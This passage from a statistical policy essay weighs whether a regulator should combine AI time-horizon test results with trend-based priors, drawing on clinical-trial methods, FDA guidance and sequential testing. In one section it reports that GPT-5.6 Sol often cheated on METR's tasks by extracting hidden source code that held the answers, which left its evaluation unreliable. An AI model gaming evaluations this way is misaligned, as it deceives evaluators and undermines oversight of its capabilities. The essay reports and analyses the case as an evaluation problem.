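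Wrong classifications are most common when capability jumps suddenly. If the prior is centred on 1 hour and the new system's true horizon is 8 hours, the regulator will clear it 92% of the time. Systems well above the limit are less likely to be wrongly cleared. With the prior from the slowest trend, a system with a 12-hour horizon has about a 3% chance of being cleared.

A regulator might want to borrow because doing so can reduce wrongful restrictions. Without a prior, the rule restricts more than half of systems with 4-hour horizons, although that is only half the limit. The slow prior cuts this share to 16%. For systems with 2-hour horizons, the rate is only 4% even without a prior, so borrowing helps most for systems within a doubling or two of the limit.

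All these rates assume normally distributed errors and a correct standard error. METR's published intervals leave out errors in the task lengths, so even without a prior, the actual false clearance rate is probably above 2.5%.

### The Kopp-Schneider result

With the slow prior, the regulator clears every system that tests below 349 minutes. A regulator with no prior would make the same decisions if it used 349 minutes as its cut-off. The fall in wrongful restrictions from 54% to 16% therefore comes entirely from accepting a 20% false clearance rate.

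Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, showed that this holds generally. Their result uses three terms from hypothesis testing. A type I error corresponds here to a false clearance, and power is the probability of clearing a system that is truly below the limit. A uniformly most powerful test has the highest power of all tests with the same limit on type I errors, whatever the true value turns out to be. The argument has four steps:

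1. The outside evidence is already fixed when the new test begins, so a rule that borrows still turns each possible test result into a decision.
2. Such a rule is therefore just one of the many possible rules that use only the new result.
3. If a uniformly most powerful test exists, no rule with the same limit on type I errors has more power.
4. Borrowing can therefore match that test at best.

For a horizon limit, the uniformly most powerful test is the plain cut-off. Under the slow prior, the regulator could restore the 2.5% rate by requiring a 99.75% posterior probability that the system is below the limit, rather than 97.5%. But this would move the cut-off back to 230 minutes, where it was without the prior. *Bayesian methods*, an article on sepsis trials, describes a plan to use an earlier trial as a prior and acknowledges that a stricter threshold would cancel the hoped-for gain in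 power.

The result requires a one-sided question, such as whether a horizon is below 8 hours, and a uniformly most powerful test, which exists for a normal estimate of a single quantity. The error limit must also hold for every true value on the wrong side of the threshold. According to *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022), the proof covers methods that discount old data when they conflict with new data. The result therefore still applies to commensurate priors and robust mixtures, although they reduce the damage from a bad prior.

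Adaptive discounting can even lose power. In one deliberately extreme example, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues combined 25 new observations with 1,000 old ones and weighted the old data by how well the two sets agreed. For some old averages, the results that led to a positive decision formed two ranges with a gap between them. In a horizon test, this would mean clearing a system that tested close to its prediction, restricting one that tested somewhat lower, and clearing one that tested lower still. The developer of the restricted system could reasonably object, because its result was better than that of the first system cleared.

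Borrowing can also reduce a test's power if a regulator writes the rule before the outside data exist, for example by requiring whatever trend is current at the time of the test. The outside data then add their own random error. In a simulation of this situation, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues found that a test with borrowing detected a real effect 57% of the time, while a test without borrowing and with the same 1.7% error rate detected it 65% of the time.

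The result also assumes that errors in the old and new data are independent. If they are correlated, the regulator can use old models in another way. Suppose a much longer test has established a predecessor's true horizon. The regulator can then see how far the ordinary suite overstated or understated it, and correct the new version's result for the error that the two versions share. If they share 70% of their error variance, the correction lowers the new test's standard error from 0.54 to 0.39 doublings. The cut-off for a 2.5% false clearance rate then rises from 230 to 284 minutes. The 2.5% limit still holds without any assumption about the new version's horizon, because the old results improve the measurement itself.

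### Several systems tested together

Trials that test several groups at once are an exception. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (Sauer, Ritz and Kieser, 2026) studies trials that give one drug to several groups of patients, such as people with different tumours. It considers the case of two groups, where the null hypothesis is that the drug works in neither. If the drug works only in the first group, the best test ignores the second group's results. If it works equally well in both, the best test pools them. Because no single test is best in both situations, there is no uniformly most powerful test, and borrowing can increase power for the combinations of effects that researchers think most likely.

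But when the drug worked in some groups and not in others, borrowing raised the risk of approving it for a group in which it didn't work. Sauer and colleagues recommend separate tests without borrowing for anyone who needs strict error control in every group. Even without that requirement, borrowing became less useful as trials grew. In their scenarios with many groups and many patients, the optimized designs did not borrow at all. They studied one method, which does not limit how much a group can borrow. With a method that does, the optimized designs might still have borrowed.

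Successive versions of a model resemble the single trial with historical data much more than the basket trial with several groups. They arrive one at a time, so when the regulator tests a new version, the earlier results are fixed and only the new version needs a decision. A company might submit a large, a medium and a small model together, which would be more like a basket trial. But a legal restriction would apply to each model separately, and a low error rate across all three would do little to make up for wrongly clearing the largest. The case for strictly controlling each model's error rate therefore remains.

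### The US drug regulator's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same conflict when drug companies want to use earlier trials. It normally requires a one-sided type I error rate of at most 2.5%. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes three ways to set the criterion for success in a Bayesian trial.

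The first is to choose the posterior threshold so that the type I error rate stays at 2.5%. FDA considers this suitable for trials that use Bayesian methods for complex adaptive designs, or that have priors with little information. The Kopp-Schneider result implies that this choice would remove the benefit of an informative prior in a simple trial.

A sponsor can instead interpret the posterior probability directly. If a trial gives a 98% probability that a drug works, the FDA can ask whether a 2% chance that it doesn't is acceptable. The FDA allows this for trials that borrow, as long as the prior accurately and comprehensively reflects the outside data. This gives up strict error control in favour of accuracy on average.

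The remaining option is to assign each error a loss based on its consequences and choose the rule with the lowest expected loss. This would help a regulator of AI systems by making explicit how much worse it considers one error than the other. Clearing a system whenever the posterior probability that it is over the limit is below 2.5% minimizes expected loss if a false clearance is 39 times as bad as a wrongful restriction. The 99.75% threshold implies a ratio of about 400.

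FDA asks for much more than a statistical criterion when a sponsor uses an informative prior. The sponsor should:

- justify borrowing, including why alternatives without it are not feasible and why the old data are relevant;
- specify the prior in the trial protocol and show that it did not select only favourable studies;
- simulate the trial under a wide range of conflicts between the prior and the new data, including one in which the drug has no effect;
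- report how much the prior influences the result, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.

The simulations can draw true effects from one prior and analyse them with another. The calculation above is a check of this kind, because horizons followed the fastest trend but the regulator used the slowest. It found that 8% of cleared systems were over the limit, compared with the 0.3% expected under the slow prior.

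To measure a prior's influence, the FDA suggests reporting the estimate from the prior alone and the prior's effective sample size, which is the number of patients that would provide as much information as the prior. For time horizons, the natural unit is tasks instead of patients. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.64 doublings has 71% of the precision of a test with a standard error of 0.54 doublings. If precision is proportional to the number of tasks, this prior is worth about 160 tasks, in addition to the 228 in the suite.

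FDA also warns against priors so strong that the new trial hardly matters. For example, if a sponsor gave adult results full weight in a pediatric trial, the adult data alone could meet the usual criteria for success. The slow-trend prior has the same fault. Its 95% interval ends at 465 minutes before any testing, so a regulator would clear a new system without running any tasks. A rule on borrowing should exclude any prior that can clear a system by itself.

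The FDA advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows. In its view, assuming that the old data are relevant is inconsistent with judging the prior by a case in which the drug has no effect. It adds that adaptive methods borrow less in that case. This is a fair objection to the error rate as a measure of influence, but a horizon regulator would have a separate reason to calculate it, because the law would exist to catch systems at or above the limit and the regulator needs to know how often the rule would miss them.

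The guidance was still a draft when Friede and Röver cited it in October 2026, and it is unclear whether FDA has finalized it since. The draft is marked as not for implementation, and even a final version would not bind companies or FDA.

### REBYOTA and the limits of the comparison

FDA's example of borrowing from an earlier trial of the same drug is REBYOTA, a fecal microbiota transplant product that helps prevent repeated infections with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The main phase 3 trial randomly assigned patients to REBYOTA or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which they received. Its primary analysis used a Bayesian model to include data from an earlier phase 2 trial, which also had a placebo group. FDA said this analysis supported the product's effectiveness, and approved it in 2022.

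REBYOTA shows that a regulator can accept borrowing in the main analysis behind an important decision, but the conditions were favourable because both trials tested the same product for the same purpose against a placebo. FDA statistician James Travis says in the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that information meant to support approval should ideally be comparable in quality to phase 3 data. An earlier horizon that a developer measured on its own tasks would fall well short of that standard.

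The comparison with drugs fails mainly because a drug stays the same between trials, whereas developers build a new model to be different. When two trials of one drug give different results, the cause is probably chance, different patients or different trial procedures, but a difference between two versions of a model may mean that the developer has improved it. A prior that pulls the new version's estimated horizon down towards the old one then understates the improvement that the regulator needs to detect.

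Drug trials also often borrow data to improve a control group. When old and new control patients are very similar, the extra data can reduce type I errors and increase power at the same time, which Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, following earlier researchers, call a "sweet spot". But a large enough difference between the control groups can push the type I error rate towards 100%. A horizon rule can't benefit in this way because it compares a system with a fixed number of hours, not with a control group.

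Medical devices are a closer parallel because manufacturers change them between generations. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* reports that device trials borrow extensively from earlier trials, but that results can vary substantially as a device evolves. FDA's 2010 guidance on device trials accepts some increase in type I errors when there is good reason to trust the old data, according to *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data*. This precedent supports a limited, justified increase, but it doesn't establish how large an increase a regulator should allow for a model from a new training run.

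### Three compromises

A regulator who wants some benefit from borrowing can limit the increase in errors, limit the weight of the prior, or borrow only when doing so makes clearance harder. The table applies each option to the three trend priors. The first figure is the false clearance rate for a system exactly at the limit, and the second is the wrongful restriction rate for a system with a 4-hour horizon.

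| Rule | 196-day trend | 131-day trend | 89-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 2.5% / 54% | 2.5% / 54% | 2.5% / 54% |
| Unlimited borrowing | 20% / 16% | 7% / 35% | 1% / 69% |
| False clearance capped at 5% | 5% / 42% | 5% / 42% | 1% / 69% |
| Prior's weight capped at 20% | 6% / 40% | 4% / 48% | 2% / 60% |
| Borrowing only towards caution | 2.5% / 54% | 2.5% / 54% | 1% / 69% |

Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, developed the capped error rate for trials that borrow control data. They find the ordinary test that would give the same decision as the Bayesian one, and set a maximum error rate to limit how far borrowing can loosen that test. They can also set a minimum error rate, so that a pessimistic prior doesn't remove too much power. In a second version, the method gradually returns to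 the ordinary test as the old and new data diverge.

For a horizon limit, a 5% cap means no prior can raise the cut-off above 259 minutes. In the first two columns, the regulator would get the same results from a 5% test with no prior, and should consider adopting that test openly. The prior helps only when the regulator looks across many systems. It allows more false clearances for systems expected to be well below the limit and fewer for those expected to be near it, which lowers the average number of mistakes if the prior is right.

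Friede and Röver object to adjusting decision thresholds in this way. They argue that if the old and new data might differ, the statistical model should allow for it, for example with an extra variance term or a heavy-tailed prior. They also consider the error calculation artificial, because it holds the true value and the old data fixed even when the two conflict, although such conflicts are unlikely under the model.

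I think the calculation is appropriate for a horizon limit, though better models are still worth having. The published trend is fixed when a new system arrives, and companies are trying to beat it, so a regulator should plan for a system at the limit with a much lower prediction, even if the prior makes that look improbable. A more flexible prior would make false clearances less common in that case, but without a cap it gives no guarantee about how common they are.

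Limiting the prior's weight is simpler to explain. Sauer and colleagues suggest limiting the effective sample size of borrowed data, which can otherwise overwhelm a group's own results. A 20% weight corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 1.08 doublings and keeps false clearances between 2% and 6% for the three trends. But it doesn't set a maximum rate of false clearances, and with a prior centred on 1 hour, the regulator would still clear 21% of systems exactly at the limit. A cap on the weight therefore works best together with a cap on the error rate.

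Borrowing only towards caution means clearing a system only if both the test alone and the posterior put it below the limit. It is the only one of the three options that preserves strict error control. Calderazzo and colleagues note that if the maximum error rate is the same as without borrowing, the old data can only make decisions more conservative, which lowers power as well as type I errors. Under this rule, the slow and middle trends do not change the table's figures, and the fast trend increases wrongful restrictions from 54% to 69%. The rule would suit a regulator who considers false clearances far worse than wrongful restrictions. It would not help one who wants to clear more systems that are truly below the limit, which would require a longer or more precise test.

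## Whether a trend prior turns a measurement into a forecast

A regulator who combines a test result with a trend prior is acting much like a police force that narrows a speed camera's wide margin of error by averaging each reading with the usual speed on that road. If the camera reads 90 mph where cars usually do 60, the force records 75. Over a year, its records may well be more accurate than the raw readings, because many extreme readings are camera errors. But the force also records 75 for drivers who really did 90, the people the camera is there to catch. A critic can fairly say that the regulator's published figure is a forecast, corrected a little by testing.

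This objection contains four claims:

- To choose a trend, a regulator has to take a side in a dispute about how fast AI is progressing.
- The regulator judges a system partly by what other systems did.
- People may later cite classifications that the trend helped to produce as evidence that the trend is continuing.
- A prior fitted to steady progress is least accurate when progress jumps or stalls, which is when a correct classification matters most.

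### A fast forecast and a slow one

In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, then shortened its forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time*, also by thezvi, quotes its forecasters as expecting that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median at about 2030.

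The same month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Naam cites evidence from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. METR's November tests give this view some support. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

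If a regulator used a trend prior, this disagreement would carry over into its forecasts. Suppose a system has a 4-hour horizon and its successor comes out six months later. METR's January doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days. If horizons now grow twice as fast as that, the successor's predicted horizon is 69 hours, and the ends of METR's range give 26 and 288 hours. Naam gives no doubling time, but the original seven-month doubling time can represent a slow view, and it predicts about 7 hours. If the regulator set a limit of 8 hours, the slow prior would be centred just below it and the fast prior far above it.

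Naam's main complaint is that METR's horizons describe benchmark tasks and are a poor guide to messy real work. A regulator who defines the limit by a named set of tasks can predict how the next system will do on them without settling that question. The pace of progress on those tasks still matters, though, and forecasters' views of it have been unstable. The Japanese editor 一色 (Isshiki) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model pushed its dates back by about four years, to May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. Eleven months later, the group was again forecasting a major milestone for 2027. A main contributor to the 2025 time horizon paper had warned on METR's site that changing a single parameter in the group's model could move the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data to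 set it.

Analysts disagree even about whether a system that has already been tested is on trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview looked like a leap on METR's chart, but Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a graph on which it is not far off the trend in Epoch AI's broader capability index. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The acceleration shows up when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a regulator without access to them would fit a slower trend than the company would.

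### Assumptions in the ordinary test

Defenders of a prior can reply that every analysis makes assumptions, and that METR's intervals already depend on the logistic curve. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* gives an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. There were only six tasks lasting two to four hours, but the model failed all of them, which lowered the whole curve.

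The post goes further and suggests that the logistic curve produces the steady exponential trend almost by construction. The replies make this doubtful. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still got an exponential trend, though with huge error bars. Another reader estimated each success rate only from tasks of similar length, and counted every length at which the rate could plausibly be 50% as a possible horizon. The trend was again similar, but the intervals were somewhat wider because this method doesn't use results on much shorter and longer tasks to locate the horizon, as the logistic curve does.

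So the ordinary interval is narrower than the results near the horizon alone can justify. But a trend prior is more open to objection than the logistic curve. A regulator can compare the curve with the tested system's own passes and failures, as the critics did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The curve also applies in the same way to a system with a 10-minute horizon and one with a 10-hour horizon, whereas a trend prior favours a particular answer before the test begins.

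### A panel of priors

If forecasters disagree, a regulator could require several priors to all put a system below the limit before clearing it. This prevents anyone from clearing a system by picking a convenient trend. However, when the priors are equally wide, the result always depends on the one with the highest centre. For Opus 4.5, the three trend priors would allow clearance at measured time horizons below 349, 277 and 199 minutes. Requiring all three to agree sets the threshold at 199 minutes, the same as using the fastest trend alone.

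The dispute therefore shifts to who is on the panel. If the regulator added a fourth prior at twice the 89-day pace, the cut-off would fall from 199 minutes to 71, and the regulator would have to restrict almost every system of interest. A majority vote would be less sensitive to one extreme forecaster, but the result would depend on how many forecasters of fast and slow growth the regulator invited.

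Another safeguard is to have a body other than the developer set the prior in advance. The FDA asks drug companies to specify how they will select sources before they search for them, and notes that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results to be borrowed. A regulator using time horizons could likewise publish its formula before METR releases the figures it will use. This would prevent a developer, or an official who has seen the test result, from choosing a trend that gives the answer they want. It would not ensure that the trend is correct, so it addresses manipulation but does not resolve the dispute between Naam and the AI Futures Project.

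### Judging one system by others

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether a court may decide against a person on evidence about a group. In L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. Any given spectator has a 50.1% chance of having sneaked in, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not", but it seems wrong for the organisers to win a case against a spectator on that basis. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) traces the problem to the lack of a causal link between the evidence and what the individual did. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012) emphasises that the evidence would be the same even if the spectator had paid.

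An industry trend fails both tests. Its prediction for a given date is the same whether the new system's true horizon is 2 hours or 20. A predecessor's result does a little better because the two versions may share data and training methods. Scores on other benchmarks come from the system itself, and only the formula that converts them into hours comes from other models.

Restricting a model, though, is a precaution, and unlike a verdict against a defendant, it doesn't blame anyone for a past act. The law often takes precautions on group evidence, as when it sets a minimum age for driving. The regulator can also test the model again, while a court can't rerun the rodeo. This weakens the case for borrowing from earlier models, because anyone willing to pay for more tasks can get evidence about the individual system.

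Enoch and colleagues' concern about incentives carries over to trend priors. If convictions depended only on attendance figures, a spectator would have less reason to buy a ticket. With a trend prior that has a standard deviation of 0.64 doublings and a test error of 0.54, the estimate gives the test 58% of the weight. A developer who holds back by building a system with half the horizon therefore lowers the system's estimated horizon by only 0.58 doublings, or about a third.

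The developer has grounds for complaint only when the prior counts against its system. When the prior helps to clear the system, other people bear the risk. The rule of borrowing only towards caution keeps strict control of false clearances, but under it, using the fastest trend would mean restricting systems that test between 199 and 230 minutes, even though their own results would clear them. This rule protects the public best, but it is also the most open to complaints about group evidence.

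### Classifications as evidence for the trend

Measured horizons are useful partly because they can show that a forecast was wrong. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's results for GPT-5, a reader replied that its 80% horizon of 25 minutes looked like strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*. If that curve had predicted 100 minutes and METR had used it as a prior with 42% of the weight, METR would have published about 45 minutes. The curve would then have appeared to miss by 1.2 doublings instead of 2, making the reader's argument much weaker.

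Adjusted figures can also show growth that isn't there. Suppose horizons stop growing, but a regulator keeps predicting one more doubling per release from its own last published figure. With the same weights and accurate tests, the published horizons rise by 0.42, 0.17 and 0.07 doublings over the next three releases and eventually settle about 64% too high. A plot of them would show progress slowing when it had stopped.

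A common reply is to restrict the prior to earlier data, which prevents the regulator from counting the new system's result twice. This doesn't break the loop in the example. Every prediction there uses only earlier releases, but the figures for those releases already contain the trend.

Publishing each result with and without the prior works better. Analysts can then fit trends to the unadjusted horizons, provided that the regulator also uses only those to build its next prior. The prior's effect on the verdicts is harder to separate. If an official report says that most of this year's leading systems were over the limit, readers may take this as a sign of rapid progress without asking how many would have been over it on their unadjusted results.

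An official figure that leans towards the trend could also encourage the spending that keeps the trend going. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies compete over METR's scores and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in hopes of continuing the chart's rise. Unadjusted figures can encourage this spending too, but when a model falls below the trend, they show the full shortfall, which can discourage investors.

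### Jumps and stalls

Suppose a regulator has measured a predecessor accurately and predicts its successor's time horizon by adding 186 days of growth at METR's 131-day doubling time, or 1.42 doublings. If progress was twice as fast, the successor's true horizon is 1.42 doublings above the prediction. If that true horizon is exactly 8 hours, the regulator clears the successor 24% of the time when using the prediction as a prior, compared with 2.5% without a prior. If progress stopped instead, and the successor has the same 4-hour horizon as its predecessor, the regulator wrongly restricts it 90% of the time with the prior, compared with 54% without it.

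The jump is the more dangerous case, since other companies, users and the regulator will have prepared for a weaker system. A robust mixture, which discards much of its prior when the results conflict with it, reduces the damage but can't remove it, because a gap of 1.42 doublings is only 1.7 times the spread the regulator should expect from ordinary scatter and test error.

Requiring a prior to predict past releases accurately before anyone uses it would weed out badly miscalibrated priors, but there are too few releases for a demanding check. Suppose a prior passes if at most one of 20 past results fell outside its 95% range. A perfectly calibrated prior would fail this check 26% of the time, and one whose 95% range covers only 85% of results would pass it 18% of the time. Past results also wouldn't help choose between the trend shapes in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between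 trajectories*, which fit them about equally well. That choice depends on the reader's priors, as Moss wrote there ("Your priors rule here").

A good record is also little help in predicting the first break in a trend. thezvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that followed. A prior that gave it the same chance could have had an excellent record until the acceleration happened.

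### Systems beyond the reach of the tasks

A prior matters most for a system that passes nearly all the tasks. On METR's curve, when the horizon *h* is far longer than the task length *t*, the two possible results have probabilities of about

$$P(\text{pass}) \approx 1, \qquad P(\text{fail}) \approx \left(\frac{t}{h}\right)^{\beta}$$

If the system fails *k* tasks, the likelihood at very long horizons is therefore proportional to *h*<sup>−*βk*</sup>. With a slope of 0.8, each failure multiplies the likelihood by 0.57 for every further doubling of *h*. Failures are the only evidence against a very long horizon, so if there are none, the likelihood is flat there and the upper tail of the posterior has the same shape as the prior's. With only a few failures, the tail depends heavily on whether those tasks were typical and whether the regulator scored them correctly.

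The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite take people 16 hours or longer.

To see what a prior would add, take the result to mean only that the horizon is 16 hours or more. This is a simplification, since METR's interval extends lower. Every horizon above 16 hours then explains the result equally well, so the posterior is the prior with everything below 16 hours cut off:

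| Prior centre | Prior s.d. (doublings) | Posterior median | Upper end of 95% interval | Chance of 40 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 0.64 | 20 h | 36 h | 1% |
| 24 h | 0.64 | 27 h | 59 h | 15% |
| 48 h | 0.64 | 48 h | 115 h | 66% |
| 24 h | 1.28 | 35 h | 158 h | 42% |

The test rules out short horizons, but the rest of the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. The choice of prior doesn't matter for an 8-hour limit, because even the lower end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview is above 8 hours. But if a rule had a second limit at 40 hours, whether the model exceeded it would depend on which prior the regulator chose.

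With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring of a few tasks made the difference. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026), in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, gives three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
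| Discard | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | not given |

Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which left fewer failures to limit the horizon from above. The resulting interval spans almost 10 doublings, compared with about two for a typical model. If a regulator treated it as roughly normal and added a trend prior with a standard deviation of 0.64 doublings, the prior would get 94% of the weight. With a prior centred on 12 hours, the estimate would drop from 71 hours to about 13. A reader who saw only the 13-hour estimate could not tell that it came mostly from the prior and very little from the test.

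METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR was open about this reasoning and may well have been right, but because its assessment relied partly on the trend, the assessment is not further evidence that the trend continued. In an earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had a usable interval of 75 to 350 minutes and described the result as on-trend after measuring it.

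OpenAI's role in the GPT-5.6 Sol report also matters to the question of who should set a prior. OpenAI provided the benchmark scores, and its communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it understood the review to cover confidential information and changed no conclusions because of the review. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A trend prior is also less reliable near the test's ceiling. According to The Decoder, METR considers results there too weak for precise extrapolation. Lee makes a similar point about Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks, and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artifact. A regulator would have to leave such results out of the trend, or give them very little weight, and then extrapolate further from older systems. METR's November suite has longer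 tasks and should raise the ceiling, but stronger systems will presumably reach the new one as well. Until longer tasks exist, a regulator can still report a lower bound, which is enough to restrict a system when the bound is above the limit. But a regulator can't use the test to enforce a limit beyond its longest tasks.

### Using the trend to choose whom to test

A regulator can also use the trend to decide which systems need a full test, and base the verdict on the test alone. METR says an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, so skipping systems that are almost certainly far below the limit saves significant work.

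The regulator should still give those systems a short screen in case the prediction is badly wrong. For example, it could give ten unrelated 8-hour tasks to a system with a predicted horizon of 1 hour. With a slope of 0.8, a system whose true horizon is 1 hour passes 16% of such tasks, and a system at the 8-hour limit passes half. If three passes trigger a full test, the screen catches 95% of systems at the limit and sends 20% of 1-hour systems for an unnecessary full test.

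After a full test with no prior, the regulator would clear about 8% of 8-hour systems, including those the screen missed. It would clear 92% if it used the same mistaken prediction of 1 hour as a prior for the verdict. Without the prior, the regulator has to do more testing and doesn't get a narrower interval for systems near the limit.

This approach largely meets the four claims. The trend's speed affects which systems must take the long test, each system's own results decide its classification, and the screen has a good chance of catching a jump. Some circularity remains because the trend determines which systems get a full test. If the regulator later fits a trend only to fully tested systems, it will leave out many that fell short of expectations. Fully testing a few of the other systems, chosen at random, would show how large that gap is.

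## Testing the same model line again and again

A regulator that runs a screen and then a full test has tested one system twice, and some companies release several versions a year. The 2.5% false clearance rate used so far applies to a single test whose size the regulator fixed in advance. Repeating tests can raise that rate, and how much depends on what the regulator repeats.

A regulator might keep adding tasks until one system's result is conclusive. If it checks the interval after every batch and clears the system the first time the upper end falls below the limit, each check gives a system exactly at the limit another chance to be cleared by mistake. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false clearance rate from 2.5% to about 7%. If testing continued indefinitely, the regulator would be certain to clear such a system eventually, because random variation would at some point push the estimate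 any fixed number of standard errors below the limit.

A developer might instead ask the regulator to repeat a finished test. If each repeat uses new tasks and a single clearance is enough, a system at the limit has a 12% chance of being cleared in five tests. If the regulator retested only the systems it had cleared and restricted any that then failed, it would wrongly restrict more systems. Combining all the results into one estimate means no one can choose among them, but it is still a way of adding tasks.

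The last kind of repetition is testing many systems, either successive releases or checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For *n* independent tests of systems at the limit,

$$P(\text{at least one false clearance}) = 1-(1-0.025)^n$$

If every system is at the limit, the chance of at least one error is 12% for a series of five and 40% for a series of twenty. Each system's own error rate is still 2.5%, and real series rarely consist entirely of systems at the limit.

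Tests on one suite aren't independent, though. If the systems share 70% of their error variance, as assumed earlier, the chances drop to about 7% and 14%. A series of twenty still has 0.5 false clearances on average, but they are concentrated in fewer series. A series with any false clearances has 3.5 on average, compared with 1.3 when errors are independent.

A regulator can reasonably keep the 2.5% rate for each separate release, since each is a separate decision and a strict test shouldn't get stricter because a company releases often. But if a developer will release whichever of several checkpoints the regulator clears, the regulator could divide the 2.5% among them. With five checkpoints, each would get 0.5%, and the cut-off in the running example would fall from 230 to 183 minutes.

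### Wald's test on 8-hour tasks

Evaluators can add tasks and check the results without raising the error rate. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a basic plan in which the investigator chooses two acceptable risks of error, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide. The underlying method, the sequential probability ratio test, comes from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

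Suppose the regulator draws tasks that take people 8 hours and gives the system one attempt at each. A system at the limit passes 50% of them, and the regulator wants at most a 2.5% chance of clearing it. The regulator also wants at least an 80% chance of clearing a system that passes 40%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 4.8 hours with a slope of 0.8.

After each task, the regulator updates the ratio of the two probabilities of the results so far:

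$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{results} \mid 40\%)}{P(\text{results} \mid 50\%)} = 0.8^{\text{passes}} \times 1.2^{\text{failures}}$$

It clears the system when Λ reaches 0.8/0.025 = 32, restricts it when Λ falls to 0.2/0.975 = 0.205, and otherwise gives the system another task. At the earliest, it can clear the system after 20 straight failures or restrict it after eight straight passes.

If the true pass rate is 40%, each task adds 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201 to ln Λ on average. Dividing the average final value by this step gives Wald's approximation for the number of tasks:

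$$E[n] \approx \frac{0.8\ln 32 + 0.2\ln 0.205}{0.0201} \approx 122$$

Testing a system at the limit takes about 71 tasks on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 194. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average at either of the two chosen pass rates. The proof doesn't cover the rates in between, but even at a pass rate of 45% the average is only about 135. Individual tests can run much longer than the average.

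METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. If the system attempted each task once and passed between 6 and 17, the test would usually end without a decision. A fixed test with 31 tasks would clear a system only if it passed nine or fewer. A system with a 40% pass rate would do that 14% of the time. Many of the 31 tasks take longer than 8 hours, so a system at the limit should pass fewer than half of them. A regulator who treated them all as 8-hour tasks would therefore clear too many systems.

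METR gets a usable interval from so few long tasks because it also fits its curve to results on shorter ones. Wald's test on 8-hour tasks needs no assumption about the curve, but timing one person on each of 122 tasks would take 976 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Wald's test requires 122 different tasks, and repeated attempts at the same tasks can't replace them. METR typically gives a system eight attempts at each task, so 31 tasks produce 248 results. That is about twice 122, but only 31 tasks count toward the requirement.

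Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average pass rate over *M* tasks with *N* attempts at each:

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar p) = \frac{v}{M} + \frac{q}{NM}$$

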